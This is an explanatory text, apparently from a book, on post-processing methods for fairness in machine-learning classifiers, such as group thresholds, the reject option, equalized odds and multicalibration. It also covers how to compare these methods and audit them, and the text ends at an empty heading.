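Post-processing changes a trained model's scores or decisions before anyone acts on them. A lender that has bought a finished model has no other option, because it can neither edit the training data nor retrain the model. *BiasGuard* (Cohen-Inger, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives closed-source models and software sold as an online service as typical cases. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a public college in Ontario that was in a similar position. The college had bought a platform that selects and trains models automatically, and used it to predict which students would finish their programmes. Staff could add new variables but couldn't change the algorithm.

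To set up an adjustment, the lender needs past applicants' model scores, groups and repayment outcomes, so selective labels are a problem here too. After that, it needs only each new applicant's score and group.

### Separate thresholds for each group

The simplest adjustment gives each group its own threshold. Hardt, Price and Srebro tried this in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups. Their hypothetical lender profits from lending to people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, which means approving a defaulter costs it about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would pay.

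| Rule for setting the thresholds | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates (equal opportunity) | 92.8% |
| Equal true and false positive rates (equalized odds) | 80.2% |
| Equal selection rates (statistical parity) | 69.8% |

Among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people when everyone faced the same threshold. Under statistical parity, they were more likely to qualify. Hardt and his colleagues counted people as defaulting if they defaulted on any of their accounts, which is far more common than defaulting on one new loan, so the order of the rules is more informative than the exact percentages.

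Equalized odds reduces accuracy more than equal opportunity does because lowering a threshold raises the true and false positive rates together. A lender can usually find a threshold for each group that gives the same true positive rate, but it may find no useful thresholds that also give the same false positive rate. Hardt and colleagues therefore use two thresholds within a group: the lender approves everyone above the upper one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and decides at random for the people in between. Random decisions cannot make predictions more accurate than a group's scores allow, so the lender has to worsen predictions for the other groups until they are as poor as those for the group that is hardest to predict.

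Groups defined by race, sex and age overlap, so a rule may need a separate threshold for each combination of memberships. Ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that for several fairness measures the best rule needs only one number per group, or ten in this case.

### The reject option

*Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control* (Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that changes only uncertain decisions. The user picks a number θ between 0.5 and 1, and the method discards ("rejects") the classifier's label whenever neither answer has a probability above θ. With θ = 0.6, this affects people whose probability of a positive label is between 0.4 and 0.6. Within this range, the method gives the positive decision to people from the disadvantaged group and the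 negative decision to people from the other group.

This is the same as using a threshold of 0.4 for one group and 0.6 for the other. The method is based on the idea that prejudice mostly affects borderline decisions. For example, a prejudiced member of an admissions committee can't easily keep out an outstanding woman, but can tip the decision on a borderline one. A more cautious version compares each borderline person with similar people from the other group, and reverses the decision only if most of them were treated differently.

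The effect depends on how many people score near the boundary. Suppose the lender's model scores good risks at 0.8 in both groups, and poor risks at 0.2 in A and 0.05 in B. With θ = 0.6 nothing changes, because nobody scores between 0.4 and 0.6. With θ = 0.8 the lender refuses everyone in A. Real scores are more spread out, but the lender should still try several values of θ on past cases.

Someone also has to decide which group is disadvantaged. McConvey and colleagues tested six post-processing methods on a replica of the college's model, using 168,550 student records. Their version of the reject option treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. There were fewer international students than domestic students, but the model already predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic students. The adjustment widened the gap, changing these rates to 92.1% and 71.3%.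 A favourable prediction also takes a student off the advisers' list, and the share of struggling international students whom the model missed rose from 56% to 58%. When the researchers instead chose the disadvantaged group by its predicted success rate, the gap narrowed.

### Equalizing odds with only yes-or-no decisions

Sometimes a model returns only a decision. Hardt and his colleagues' method then assigns each group two probabilities: the chance of a loan for someone the model approved, and the chance for someone it refused. In the lender example, call these p and q for group B. To match A's rates, they must satisfy two equations:

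0.80 × p + 0.20 × q = 0.80 (true positive rate)

0.05 × p + 0.95 × q = 0.20 (false positive rate)

The solution is p = 0.96 and q = 0.16. The lender approves 96% of the people in B whom the model approved and 16% of those it refused, and does not change the decisions in A.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved in B | 160 | 160 |
| Defaulters approved in B | 40 | 160 |
| B's true positive rate | 80% | 80% |
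| B's false positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| B's positive predictive value | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy for both groups together | 86% | 80% |

The lender approves 128 people chosen at random from the 800 it used to refuse in B, and about six of them would repay. It also refuses eight people chosen at random from the 200 it used to approve in B, and about six of them would have repaid. The gap between the groups closes because the predictions for B get worse, and B's repayers as a group gain nothing.

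The best choice of p and q depends on what each mistake costs. Hardt and his colleagues find it with linear programming, a standard technique for minimizing a cost under constraints. If both mistakes cost the same, this method gives the result above. If approving someone who would default costs three times as much as refusing someone who would repay, the cheapest way for this lender to equalize the odds is to refuse everyone, even though its original classifier would still be worth using.

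Statistical parity requires a bigger change. To match A, the lender has to approve 500 people in B, and at least 300 of them will default because only 200 people in B would repay. Even a lender that knew exactly who would repay would have to approve 300 defaulters, though it would satisfy equalized odds without any adjustment. With the information it actually has, the lender would approve 325 defaulters in B, and overall accuracy would fall to 72.5%.

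### Calibrating the scores within each group

Suppose the lender's model gives every good risk a score of 0.8 and every poor risk 0.11. The lower score is right on average, since 140 of the 1,300 poor risks would repay, but the share who would repay is 20% in group A and 5% in group B. To calibrate within groups, the lender replaces 0.11 with 0.20 in A and 0.05 in B. Both new scores are still below the cut-off of 0.4, so no decision changes.

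Pleiss and colleagues name three common ways to calibrate scores, each of which a lender can apply separately to each group. Histogram binning sorts people into bands by score and replaces each score with the share of people in that band who had a positive outcome. Isotonic regression fits a rising, step-shaped curve from the old scores to the observed outcomes. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve, which needs less data but corrects only distortions of roughly that shape.

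*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that a model with low prediction error is often already calibrated within groups, which leaves little to correct. If a model can tell the groups apart, giving group B's poor risks a score of 0.11 when 5% of them repay is an error that ordinary training tends to remove.

Calibration can also widen the gap between groups' error rates. When McConvey and her colleagues calibrated the college's scores separately for domestic and international students, the gap between the two groups' false positive rates grew from 3.9 to 12.5 percentage points. The false positive rate here is the share of struggling students predicted to succeed.

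Calibration can coexist with one constraint on errors, and Pleiss and his colleagues worked out how to combine them. They measure errors on the scores themselves. A repayer with a score of 0.8 falls short of a perfect score by 0.2, and the average shortfall acts as a false negative rate. The average score of defaulters acts as a false positive rate. The lender's calibrated scores give:

| | Group A | Group B |
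|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall among repayers | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Average score among defaulters | 0.32 | 0.09 |

To equalize the shortfalls, the lender makes A's scores less informative by replacing a random sixth of them with A's base rate, 0.5. A's shortfall rises to 0.35, and the scores stay calibrated because half of any large random selection from A would repay. But the average score of A's defaulters also rises to 0.35, so the gap in the table's second row widens. The decisions also become less equal, because everyone who now scores 0.5 clears the cut-off of 0.4. This raises A's true positive rate from 80% to 83%, while B's stays at 80%.

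Equalizing the average scores of defaulters is impossible here. The least informative calibrated score for B is 0.2 for everyone, which would give B's defaulters an average of only 0.20, compared with 0.32 for A's. Pleiss and his colleagues met the same obstacle when they tried to equalize false positive rates between Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. On a set of heart disease records, the combination reduced accuracy very little because the two age groups had similar weighted errors from the start.

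They prove that no other method could satisfy both conditions with fewer errors unless the predictions for the worse-served group improve. But they call their solution "fundamentally unsatisfactory", since it makes one group's scores worse and chooses at random whose information to withhold. They advise choosing either calibration or equal error rates.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a way around this by separating the scores from the decisions. It shows that calibrated scores can lead a rational decision-maker to decisions with equal error rates. In the earlier example, where everyone in B scored either 0.50 or 0.06, a loan officer can equalise error rates by applying one cut-off to all applicants without looking at anyone's group, but accuracy still falls to 80%.

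### Multicalibration

Calibration within groups still allows a lender to give everyone in B a score of 0.2 and refuse them all. To rule this out, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, propose multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated in a large collection of overlapping subgroups. The collection might contain every sizeable set of people that a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree can pick out, so nobody has to name the subgroups in advance. For every set S in the collection and every score v, apart from very small numbers of people, the scores must satisfy

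| average true chance among people in S who score v − v | ≤ α

where α is the error the user will tolerate.

The algorithm looks for a subgroup that breaks this condition, corrects its scores and starts again. Suppose everyone in B scores 0.2. Of the 200 people in B with high incomes, 80% would repay, so the algorithm raises their scores to 0.8. Only 5% of the other 800 would repay, so it lowers theirs to 0.05. The average squared error in B falls from 0.16 to 0.07. Every correction reduces this error by at least some minimum amount, so the algorithm eventually stops.

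Unlike most fairness adjustments, multicalibration therefore doesn't reduce accuracy as measured by squared error. However, *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out that it makes the model more complex. Hébert-Johnson and her colleagues assume that the recorded outcomes are unbiased, so multicalibration doesn't correct label bias.

Early multicalibration algorithms were too slow for large systems. According to *MCGrad* (2025), the time and memory that one of them needed grew at least in proportion to the number of groups. MCGrad instead trains a series of small decision trees to correct the scores, and a company uses it in production. A separate correction step isn't always worthwhile. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites benchmark tests in which ordinary isotonic regression produced better multicalibration than setting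 aside part of the data for a special correction step.

Multicalibration leaves error rates unequal, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with the example of a weather forecast. A forecaster gives a rainy city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and a dry city a 20% chance. It rains on eight of the days in the rainy city and two in the dry one. The forecasts are excellent, but on the days that turn out sunny, the rainy city was given a much higher chance of rain. Its mayor might object to this, but nobody could have known beforehand which days would be sunny.

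Hardt and his colleagues want the decision-maker to bear the burden of this uncertainty. A lender that must give people who would repay an equal chance of a loan in every group loses money when it predicts one group badly, so it has a reason to collect better information about that group. How much this helps depends on whether better information exists. A lender that has never studied group B can probably improve its predictions, though the forecaster may already be predicting as well as anyone can.

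### Objections to adjusting outputs

Many of these methods need to know each applicant's group when the decision is made, and two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their group. Discrimination law may forbid that, and some applicants won't disclose their group. Kamiran and colleagues reply that when the only available data are biased, nobody can control discrimination effectively without knowing people's groups. Keeping the group out of the decision can also backfire, as when the reductions approach cut the chance of a loan for B's repayers from 80% to 27%.

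Some newer methods are designed to avoid the problem. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) includes a version that uses predictions of each person's group and outcome, which brings back the risks of guessing someone's group. *CAFP* (2026) averages the model's outputs for two queries per applicant and needs no group label. *BiasGuard* does use the group, but only to check whether changing it would change the decision. If so, it averages the applicant's score with the scores of similar synthetic people from the other group. Cohen-Inger and colleagues report that this improved equalized odds by 31% and reduced accuracy by 0.09%. However, the check finds nothing if the model doesn't take the group as an input, even when the model relies on a proxy such as the applicant's district.

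Randomness is harder to defend, because an applicant who loses a loan in a lottery can't learn anything from the refusal or correct a mistake in their record. The stakes are higher for patients in treatment for opioid addiction, and *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* applies a method that may randomize between thresholds to predictions about them. The lottery can also be hidden inside software. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, got different results from identical runs of ThresholdOptimizer, a free tool based on Hardt and his colleagues' method, until he fixed the tool's random seed. A fixed seed makes the draw repeatable, but the selection is still random. A lender can avoid the lottery by settling for equal opportunity, which usually requires only one fixed threshold per group.

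The thresholds can look arbitrary. Statistical parity, for instance, doesn't determine what the shared selection rate should be. In one test, McConvey and her colleagues set thresholds so that the model would predict success for about half of each group. The share of successful students it correctly identified fell from 92% to 63% for domestic students and from 98% to 50% for international students. It also flagged more than half of all students as at risk, when advisers could typically handle 8% to 25%. Defenders of group thresholds can answer that a single threshold is also a choice. In the credit data, Black applicants who would have repaid a loan had a much lower chance of getting one under a single threshold.

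A deeper limitation is that scores, groups and outcomes alone aren't enough to determine why scores differ between groups. Hardt and his colleagues construct two cases with identical statistics. In one, the score penalizes people for something like the language they speak at home, which predicts the outcome only because it indicates their group. In the other, the score uses wealth, which directly affects whether people can repay. The equalized-odds adjustment is the same in both cases, but it removes profiling in the first and compensates a poorer group in the second. A lender that sees only the outputs can't tell which of these the adjustment is doing.

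Hardt and his colleagues recommend post-processing only when investing in better data and features is no longer an option. Narla's tests suggest that its effect also depends on the size of the original gap in selection rates. Across eight evaluations, ThresholdOptimizer narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 5. Two of the evaluations used the same law school data, which weakens this evidence. The five large gaps that had not narrowed did so when Narla either left out very small groups or set the thresholds on records that the model had not seen in training.

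## What experiments show when the methods are compared

Narla tested a single tool, but a lender choosing among all the methods needs experiments that run several of them on the same data. Such experiments can easily mislead. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, identify two common errors. One is comparing methods that start from different models, so that a strong model makes a weak fairness method look good. The other is comparing methods that leave different gaps between groups. Output adjustments for equalized odds usually close the gap completely, while many methods that change the data or the training only narrow it.

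The lender's figures show how much the second error can matter. When the lender equalized the odds by raising B's false positive rate from 5% to 20%, accuracy fell from 86% to 80%. Suppose a rival method has an accuracy of 83% but leaves an eight-point gap between the false positive rates. Its apparent three-point advantage comes from allowing that gap, because the lender would also reach 83% if it allowed the same gap and raised B's rate only to 12%.

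A fair comparison needs a curve for each method, showing the best accuracy it reaches at every size of gap between groups. The methods should start from the same model and use the same training and test records, and researchers should repeat the comparison on several random splits of the data. In 2019 Sorelle Friedler and colleagues found that the results of fairness methods changed noticeably with the split and with how researchers had prepared the data. In *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Nagireddy, Ju and colleagues reviewed earlier benchmarks and concluded that no single method worked well in every case.

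### How much a small group can show

Every rate in an audit is an estimate, and the error can be large when the group is small. For a rate measured on n people, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

If a classifier approves 16 of 20 people who would repay, its measured true positive rate is 0.8, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 0.18. The real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 98%. A formula better suited to small samples gives 58% to 92%. For two such groups of 20, the margin of error for the difference between their rates is about 25 percentage points.

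The lender's groups are larger, but their true positive rates are still uncertain, with a margin of error of 5.5 points for the 200 repayers in B and 3.5 points for the 500 in A. If these applicants are a sample of the lender's future applicants, their equal true positive rates are compatible with a real gap of up to 6.6 points in either direction.

Auditors often report a problem whenever the gap between groups exceeds a fixed limit, such as 10 percentage points, regardless of group size. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the limit with a statistical test that compares one group's selection rate with everyone else's. The test uses four counts, the numbers of people selected and refused inside the group and outside it. If all four are at least 30, a standard large-sample formula gives an interval for the gap. Otherwise, a computer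 starts from the assumption that all rates are equally likely, draws many sets of rates that fit the counts, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting gaps as the interval. The classifier fails the test for that group if the interval excludes zero.

The same calculation shows how extreme a result has to be before it counts as evidence that a small group is at a disadvantage:

| Share of all people refused | Weakest result in the group that counts as evidence |
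|---|---|
| 30% | 6 of 10 refused |
| 40% | 8 of 10 refused |
| 50% | 9 of 10 refused |
| 90% | 35 of 35 refused |

In the last case, no result from a group of fewer than 35 can show a disadvantage. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara's June 2026 thesis, includes this work and calls such sizes a "no-power zone".

Ferrara and his colleagues tried the test on census income data and the COMPAS data, splitting each dataset at random 20 times. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the gap exceeded a fixed limit of 10 points in about half of the splits, but there was never enough evidence for the group to fail the test. For one large group in the census data, the gap stayed below the limit, but the test detected it. An earlier proposal multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population, but no single limit on that product separated the groups that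 failed the test from those that passed.

A small group that passes the test may still face a large disadvantage that nobody can detect yet, and a very large group can fail because of a gap too small to matter. An auditor who tests 40 groups at the 5% level should expect about two false alarms even if no real gaps exist. Ferrara and colleagues ask auditors to report every measure they tried, because anyone who can pick among many measures can find one that hides a problem.

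### Adjusting the most accurate model

Cruz and Hardt ran the largest comparison designed to avoid both errors they identified. It covered four standard types of model, alone and combined with two pre-processing and three in-processing methods, including both versions of the reductions approach. They trained each of the 20 combinations with 50 settings, which made 1,000 models per dataset. The main datasets were five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, with four racial groups. Additional tests brought the total to 11,000 models on six datasets.

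To make the models comparable, they "unprocessed" each one by choosing a separate threshold for each group to get the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. The resulting accuracy shows how good the model's underlying scores are. They then took the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy and adjusted its thresholds to meet each possible limit on the equalized odds gap in turn. On all the datasets, this model matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within the margin of error.

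The success of threshold adjustment in these experiments agrees with a 2016 theorem by Hardt, Price and Srebro, which shows that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, adjusting its thresholds is close to the best way to equalize error rates. The most accurate models in the experiments all used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. Such models probably come close to the best possible scores on tabular data. According to Cruz and Hardt, researchers had widely assumed that a method as simple as threshold adjustment must be second-best, and hundreds of papers claimed to improve on it.

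Pre-processing and in-processing were still of some use. On three of the five survey tasks, the most accurate model came from a fairness method, which had apparently found better scores. But the randomized version of the reductions approach took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting, and learned fair representations closed the gap only with a large loss of accuracy.

The finding covers only equalized odds and tabular data, so it may not hold for images or text. A lender that can't use each applicant's group when making a decision has to choose another method, even if it is less accurate.

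Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, tested almost 400 variations on ten datasets and reached a similar conclusion about predictive parity, which they measured by the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group. Gradient boosting with no fairness method often did at least as well as neural networks with one, in both predictive performance and fairness. Predictive parity was also hard to achieve without any data on group membership. A lender that uses a neural network on tabular data should probably try a better model before a fairness method.

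### Who gains and who loses

Because a gap can close without helping the worse-off group, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, measured each group separately. They applied eight methods to 44 tasks, which they made by combining five datasets, their protected attributes and four types of model, and ran each method 20 times per task. In the 32 tasks with a single protected attribute, the average true positive rates of four of the methods were:

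| Method | Better-off group | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| Reweighing | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Adversarial training | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Adjusting outputs for equalized odds | 66.0% | 63.1% |
| FairSMOTE (adds synthetic records and removes labels it judges biased) | 66.9% | 68.7% |

Across all eight methods, the better-off group's selection rate fell significantly in 52% of cases, and the worse-off group's rose in 64%. When two protected attributes were combined to form four groups, the most favoured group usually lost and the least favoured usually gained. The second most favoured group lost about as often as it gained.

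"Zero-sum trade-off", Chen and colleagues' term for this pattern, is too strong. With FairSMOTE, for example, the worse-off group gained about eight points on average and the better-off group lost less than four. The worse-off group's false positive rate also rose in 61% of cases. The researchers count this as a benefit because the positive decision is the favourable one, but a borrower who gets a loan and then defaults may be harmed.

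In tests by Zietlow and colleagues, fairness methods lowered image classifiers' performance for every group. Philosophers call it levelling down when a result is more equal but nobody is better off. Chen and colleagues cite another team's finding that fairness methods for image and language tasks hurt the best-off group without helping the worst-off one.

This is probably because large image models make almost no errors in training, so they look fair there and then fail on new images. The tabular models still misclassified 9% of their training records on average, and the changes for each group were similar in the training and test data. But a method can still harm the group it is supposed to help when it is used on tabular data. Reweighing, for instance, raised the minority's false negative rate in the simulated medical data of Ionescu and colleagues, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine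 Learning* identifies other cases in which fairness constraints leave certain subgroups significantly worse off.

Chen and colleagues also tried to avoid any losses by using MirrorFair only for the worse-off group and keeping the original decisions for everyone else. MirrorFair combines a model trained on the real records with one trained on a copy in which everyone's group is switched. Compared with using MirrorFair for everybody, this raised the better-off group's selection rate in 19 of 32 tasks and left the worse-off group's almost unchanged. Accuracy was about the same in 28 tasks. The gap in selection rates was wider in 16 tasks because the better-off group no longer lost anything.

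This works when the number of positive decisions can grow. The one-sided version raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 points on average, compared with 2.3 for the ordinary version. A college with a fixed number of places couldn't admit more applicants, so giving a place to one would mean taking it from another.

### Language models against conventional methods

Researchers have recently tried using large language models as classifiers by describing a person in words and asking the model for a prediction. The prompt usually includes a few past cases with their outcomes, and the researcher tries to make the predictions fairer through the choice of cases, for example by taking equal numbers from each group. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight such methods with eight conventional ones on six tasks, using data from the census, COMPAS and 30,000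 credit card customers.

On average across the six tasks, the conventional methods' fairness gaps were 48% to 60% smaller than the language model's, depending on the measure, and their accuracy was 11% higher. In the task of predicting reoffending, the gap in selection rates between racial groups was 12 percentage points with conventional methods and 39 with the language model.

That model was GPT-4o mini, which is small and cheap. Four stronger models, including GPT-5, also did worse than the conventional methods in 46 of 56 comparisons on the census data. The leading models are now well ahead of all of these, so the difference may have narrowed. The study didn't test a language model that writes and runs code to train a conventional classifier, which is now an obvious way to use one.

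Earlier studies had reported good results for language models. Li and colleagues found that much of the disagreement with those studies comes from the test data. The earlier studies used balanced test sets, with equal numbers of people from each group and equal numbers of positive and negative cases. When Li and her colleagues switched to test sets with the natural proportions, the average gap in selection rates more than doubled.

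For example, suppose an auditor tests the lender's classifier on equal numbers of repayers and defaulters from each group. It approves 80% of the repayers in both groups, 20% of the defaulters in A and 5% of those in B. The selection rates are then 50% in A and 42.5% in B, a gap of 7.5 points. The same classifier produces a gap of 30 points among the real applicants. Balancing the test set removes the difference in base rates, which caused most of the 30-point gap.

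Balancing shouldn't systematically change true positive rates, yet the gap in those rates between groups also grew in the test with natural proportions, from 9 to 17 points for racial groups. This may be because the numbers were small. Each test set had 512 people, and a random 512 from the census data include only about a dozen high earners who aren't white. The researchers recorded the size of each gap but not its direction, so random errors couldn't cancel out and made the average gap look larger.

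A prompt with 16 past cases also uses very little of the available data. Training two language models further on all the records made them fairer and more accurate. They then significantly beat conventional methods in 9 of 24 comparisons of predictive performance, but in none of the 18 comparisons of fairness. The extra training cost about $8 and took an hour per task.

The results can't show which conventional method is best, because Chen's and Li's teams both reported one result per method instead of a full curve of accuracy against fairness. On the COMPAS data with sex as the protected attribute, MirrorFair had an accuracy of 64.8% and a gap in true positive rates of 9 points. Adjusting the outputs for equalized odds gave 60.9% and 2.5 points. Cruz and Hardt would relax the adjustment until it also left a gap of 9 points, then compare the accuracies. Such differences may explain why studies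 rank the same methods differently.

### Whether fairness costs accuracy

The first of Caton and Haas's four dilemmas is that making a model fairer often makes it less accurate. If a lender already uses the most accurate rule its data allow, any change made for fairness can lower its accuracy but not raise it. The lender lost accuracy under equalized odds and even more under statistical parity. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, the models trained without any fairness constraint were generally among the most accurate and the least fair.

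Real models are rarely the best possible, however, and some of the fairness methods in those experiments were more accurate on new data than ordinary gradient boosting. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computing time may have helped these methods. They also cite work suggesting that a fairness constraint can help a model learn about rare groups when labels contain errors.

Improving fairness can also cause very little loss of accuracy in practice. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied programmes that allocate a limited resource. They found negligible trade-offs across several policy areas, whatever the size of the programme or of the protected groups, and the result held over time. They had earlier found the same in a Los Angeles project that used social services to keep people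 out of jail.

These findings are consistent with the lender's losses, because the size of the loss depends on the fairness measure and on how likely the next applicants are to repay. The lender's classifier already satisfies equal opportunity, so it would lose nothing by adopting that measure. To reach statistical parity, it has to approve people in B with a 5% chance of repaying, because no remaining applicants in B have a better chance. If it could instead replace 100 people in A who had a 50% chance with 100 people in B who had a 45% chance, it would expect only five fewer repaid loans. Programmes with many applicants near the cut-off may often face similarly small losses.

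A more basic objection is to how accuracy is measured. Researchers usually count how often a model agrees with the recorded labels. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, point out that if past discrimination has corrupted the labels, disagreeing with them is sometimes correct. Suppose the lender's records wrongly list 100 people in B as defaulters, and the current classifier refuses them all. A new classifier that approves those 100 but otherwise makes the same decisions would have lower measured accuracy, because the correct approvals would be counted as errors.

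| | Gap in selection rates | Accuracy by the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current classifier | 30 points | 86% | 81% |
| New classifier | 20 points | 81% | 86% |

Fairness lowers accuracy by five points when measured against the recorded labels, but raises it by five when measured against the correct ones. Cooper and Abrams argue that when the recorded labels reflect past unfairness, the measured trade-off is between fairness and that unfairness. They also object to the phrase "cost of fairness", because researchers could just as well speak of the cost of accuracy, and the usual phrase implies that only fairness needs to be justified.

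The objection is sound when independent evidence shows that the labels are wrong, as it did when Obermeyer's team compared medical costs with patients' actual illnesses. But if the lender's records are accurate, the objection doesn't apply, because the extra defaults under statistical parity are real and somebody has to pay for them.

Some researchers hope to escape the trade-off by collecting more information about the disadvantaged group, which could make predictions both fairer and more accurate. Cooper and Abrams warn that this can mean more surveillance of people the authorities already watch more closely than others. A lender could reduce that burden by asking only for a few facts likely to help.

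### What the standard datasets can show

Most of these experiments use a few public datasets. The three classic ones are Adult (census income data), COMPAS and German Credit. ACSIncome is a newer replacement for Adult and one of the five survey tasks that Cruz and Hardt used.

| Dataset | People | Date of the data | What a model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 49,000 | 1994 | Income above $50,000 |
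| COMPAS | 6,200 | 2013–2014 | Another arrest within two years |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 1973–1975 | Good or bad credit |
| ACSIncome | 1,600,000 | 2018 | Income |

German Credit is the weakest dataset. A test set containing 30% of it has only 300 people, and a selection rate of 70% in a group of 100 has a margin of error of nine percentage points. According to Cruz and Hardt, its coding also makes it impossible to recover people's sex accurately. They refused to use it or COMPAS, in which other researchers had found measurement errors and "label leakage", meaning that the inputs give away information about the outcome. Of the 44 tasks in the study by Chen and colleagues, 24 use one of these two datasets, and eight depend on sex as German Credit records it.

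The Adult dataset is large enough to show whether a method narrows a gap on ordinary tabular data, and its wide use allows comparison with older work. But the data is more than thirty years old, and the task is to predict people's incomes, not to make decisions about them. Nobody in the data applied for anything, so a method that does well on Adult may still fail when a lender learns the outcomes only of the people it approved.

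The newer survey data fix the problems of age and size. The five tasks cover income, employment, health insurance, commuting and moving house, with between 600,000 and 2.3 million records each. In a group of 10,000 people, the margin of error for any rate is at most one percentage point, so researchers can study smaller groups and detect smaller differences between methods. But the data are still survey answers from one country, and they don't record decisions by lenders or employers. Researchers can use them to find which method best equalizes error rates on the survey data, but not to learn what happens to people after a bank or a welfare office starts using it.

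## What the surveys cover, what they miss and who uses the methods

Surveys can disagree about which methods researchers prefer. Hort and colleagues found post-processing in 56 of 341 publications, or 16%. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, found it in 45 of 95 studies, or 47%, and concluded that research focuses mainly on post-processing.

### Why two surveys disagree

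Hort and colleagues searched six databases for publications that combined a term such as "machine learning" with one such as "fairness-aware" or "debias". Nepomuceno and Petrillo searched only Scopus, for computer science papers with both "software" and "fairness" in the title, abstract or keywords. Researchers who propose new ways to train classifiers seldom have a reason to write "software", so the second search favours work by software engineers, many of whom test finished systems.

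The rules for including studies also differ. Hort and colleagues kept only methods that reduce bias in classifiers for tabular data. Nepomuceno and Petrillo also accepted studies that only test or analyse a system, and they counted any work done after training, including evaluating a model or explaining its behaviour, as post-processing. Their survey would therefore count a program that searches a trained classifier for discrimination without changing it as post-processing, while Hort and colleagues would exclude it.

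Nepomuceno and Petrillo published the list of studies in each category, so anyone can recount them. They list 44 post-processing studies, one fewer than their stated total. Of the 44, 26 also appear in their category for verification and validation problems, and 21 are missing from their list of 56 studies that reduce bias. Counting only the 56 gives the last column of this table:

| When the work takes place | Hort and colleagues, 341 publications | Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 95 studies | Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 56 studies that reduce bias |
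|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 123 (36%) | 33 (35%) | 18 (32%) |
| During training | 212 (62%) | 30 (32%) | 28 (50%) |
| After training | 56 (16%) | 45 (47%) | 23 (41%) |

(The percentages in a column can add up to more than 100, because one study may cover several stages.)

In-processing now has the largest share in both surveys. Post-processing still has a larger share in the 2025 survey than in the other, perhaps because the 2025 survey counts refining an already trained model as post-processing.

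Hort and colleagues last searched in July 2022, so their survey can't include Cruz and Hardt's 2023 results in favour of adjusting thresholds. They checked only the first 1,000 of the 8,738 results Google Scholar gave in the first round. They also started from 100 publications in four earlier surveys, including the one by Caton and Haas, so their collection partly reflects earlier authors' choices.

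It can also be unclear what a survey counts. The three stages in the first column add up to 391, which is 50 more than the number of publications. If each publication belongs to at least one stage, at most 50 can belong to more than one, but Hort and colleagues give the number as 70. They may have included publications that combine several methods from the same stage.

A count of publications also says little about how well a method works. Threshold adjustment is simple, which leaves less to write papers about.

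Counting studies is more useful for finding neglected subjects. Of the 95 studies that Nepomuceno and Petrillo reviewed, 75 look for bias but only 21 try to explain it. Only six deal with defining the problem, the stage at which CarCorp replaced "good leads" with a credit score above 500. In 82 of the studies, every author worked at a university or research centre.

### When the output is a number

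In 2020 Caton and Haas described an "overwhelming emphasis on binary classification", meaning yes-or-no decisions. The survey by Hort and colleagues can't be used to check this, because it covers only classification. Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025) provide separate evidence from software in *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*. Of the 62 free tools they examined, 52 support classification, 34 support regression and 10 support language models or other text processing.

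Suppose the lender uses regression to predict how much each applicant can afford to borrow. The simplest fairness measure compares the groups' average predictions, but two groups can have the same average and very different predictions. For example, if the model predicts $6,000 for everyone in group A, but $2,000 for half of group B and $10,000 for the other half, both averages are $6,000. Statistical parity is stricter and requires the whole distribution of predictions to be the same in both groups.

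Other measures compare errors. Suppose the predictions are wrong by an average of $500 for A and $1,200 for B. The lender could meet a rule requiring equal errors by making its predictions for A worse until they are also wrong by an average of $1,200. Caton and Haas describe an alternative called bounded group loss, which sets a maximum error for every group. If the maximum is $800, the lender has to improve its predictions for B, and making those for A worse doesn't help. The lender may be unable to meet the limit if it has too little information about B.

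Regression errors also have a direction. Suppose a model overestimates what everyone in group A can afford to borrow by $500 and underestimates it by $500 for everyone in group B. The errors are the same size in both groups, but a lender using the model would encourage people in A to borrow too much and deny people in B money they could repay. An auditor should therefore check the average signed error as well as the average size of the errors.

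### Recommendations and the people behind them

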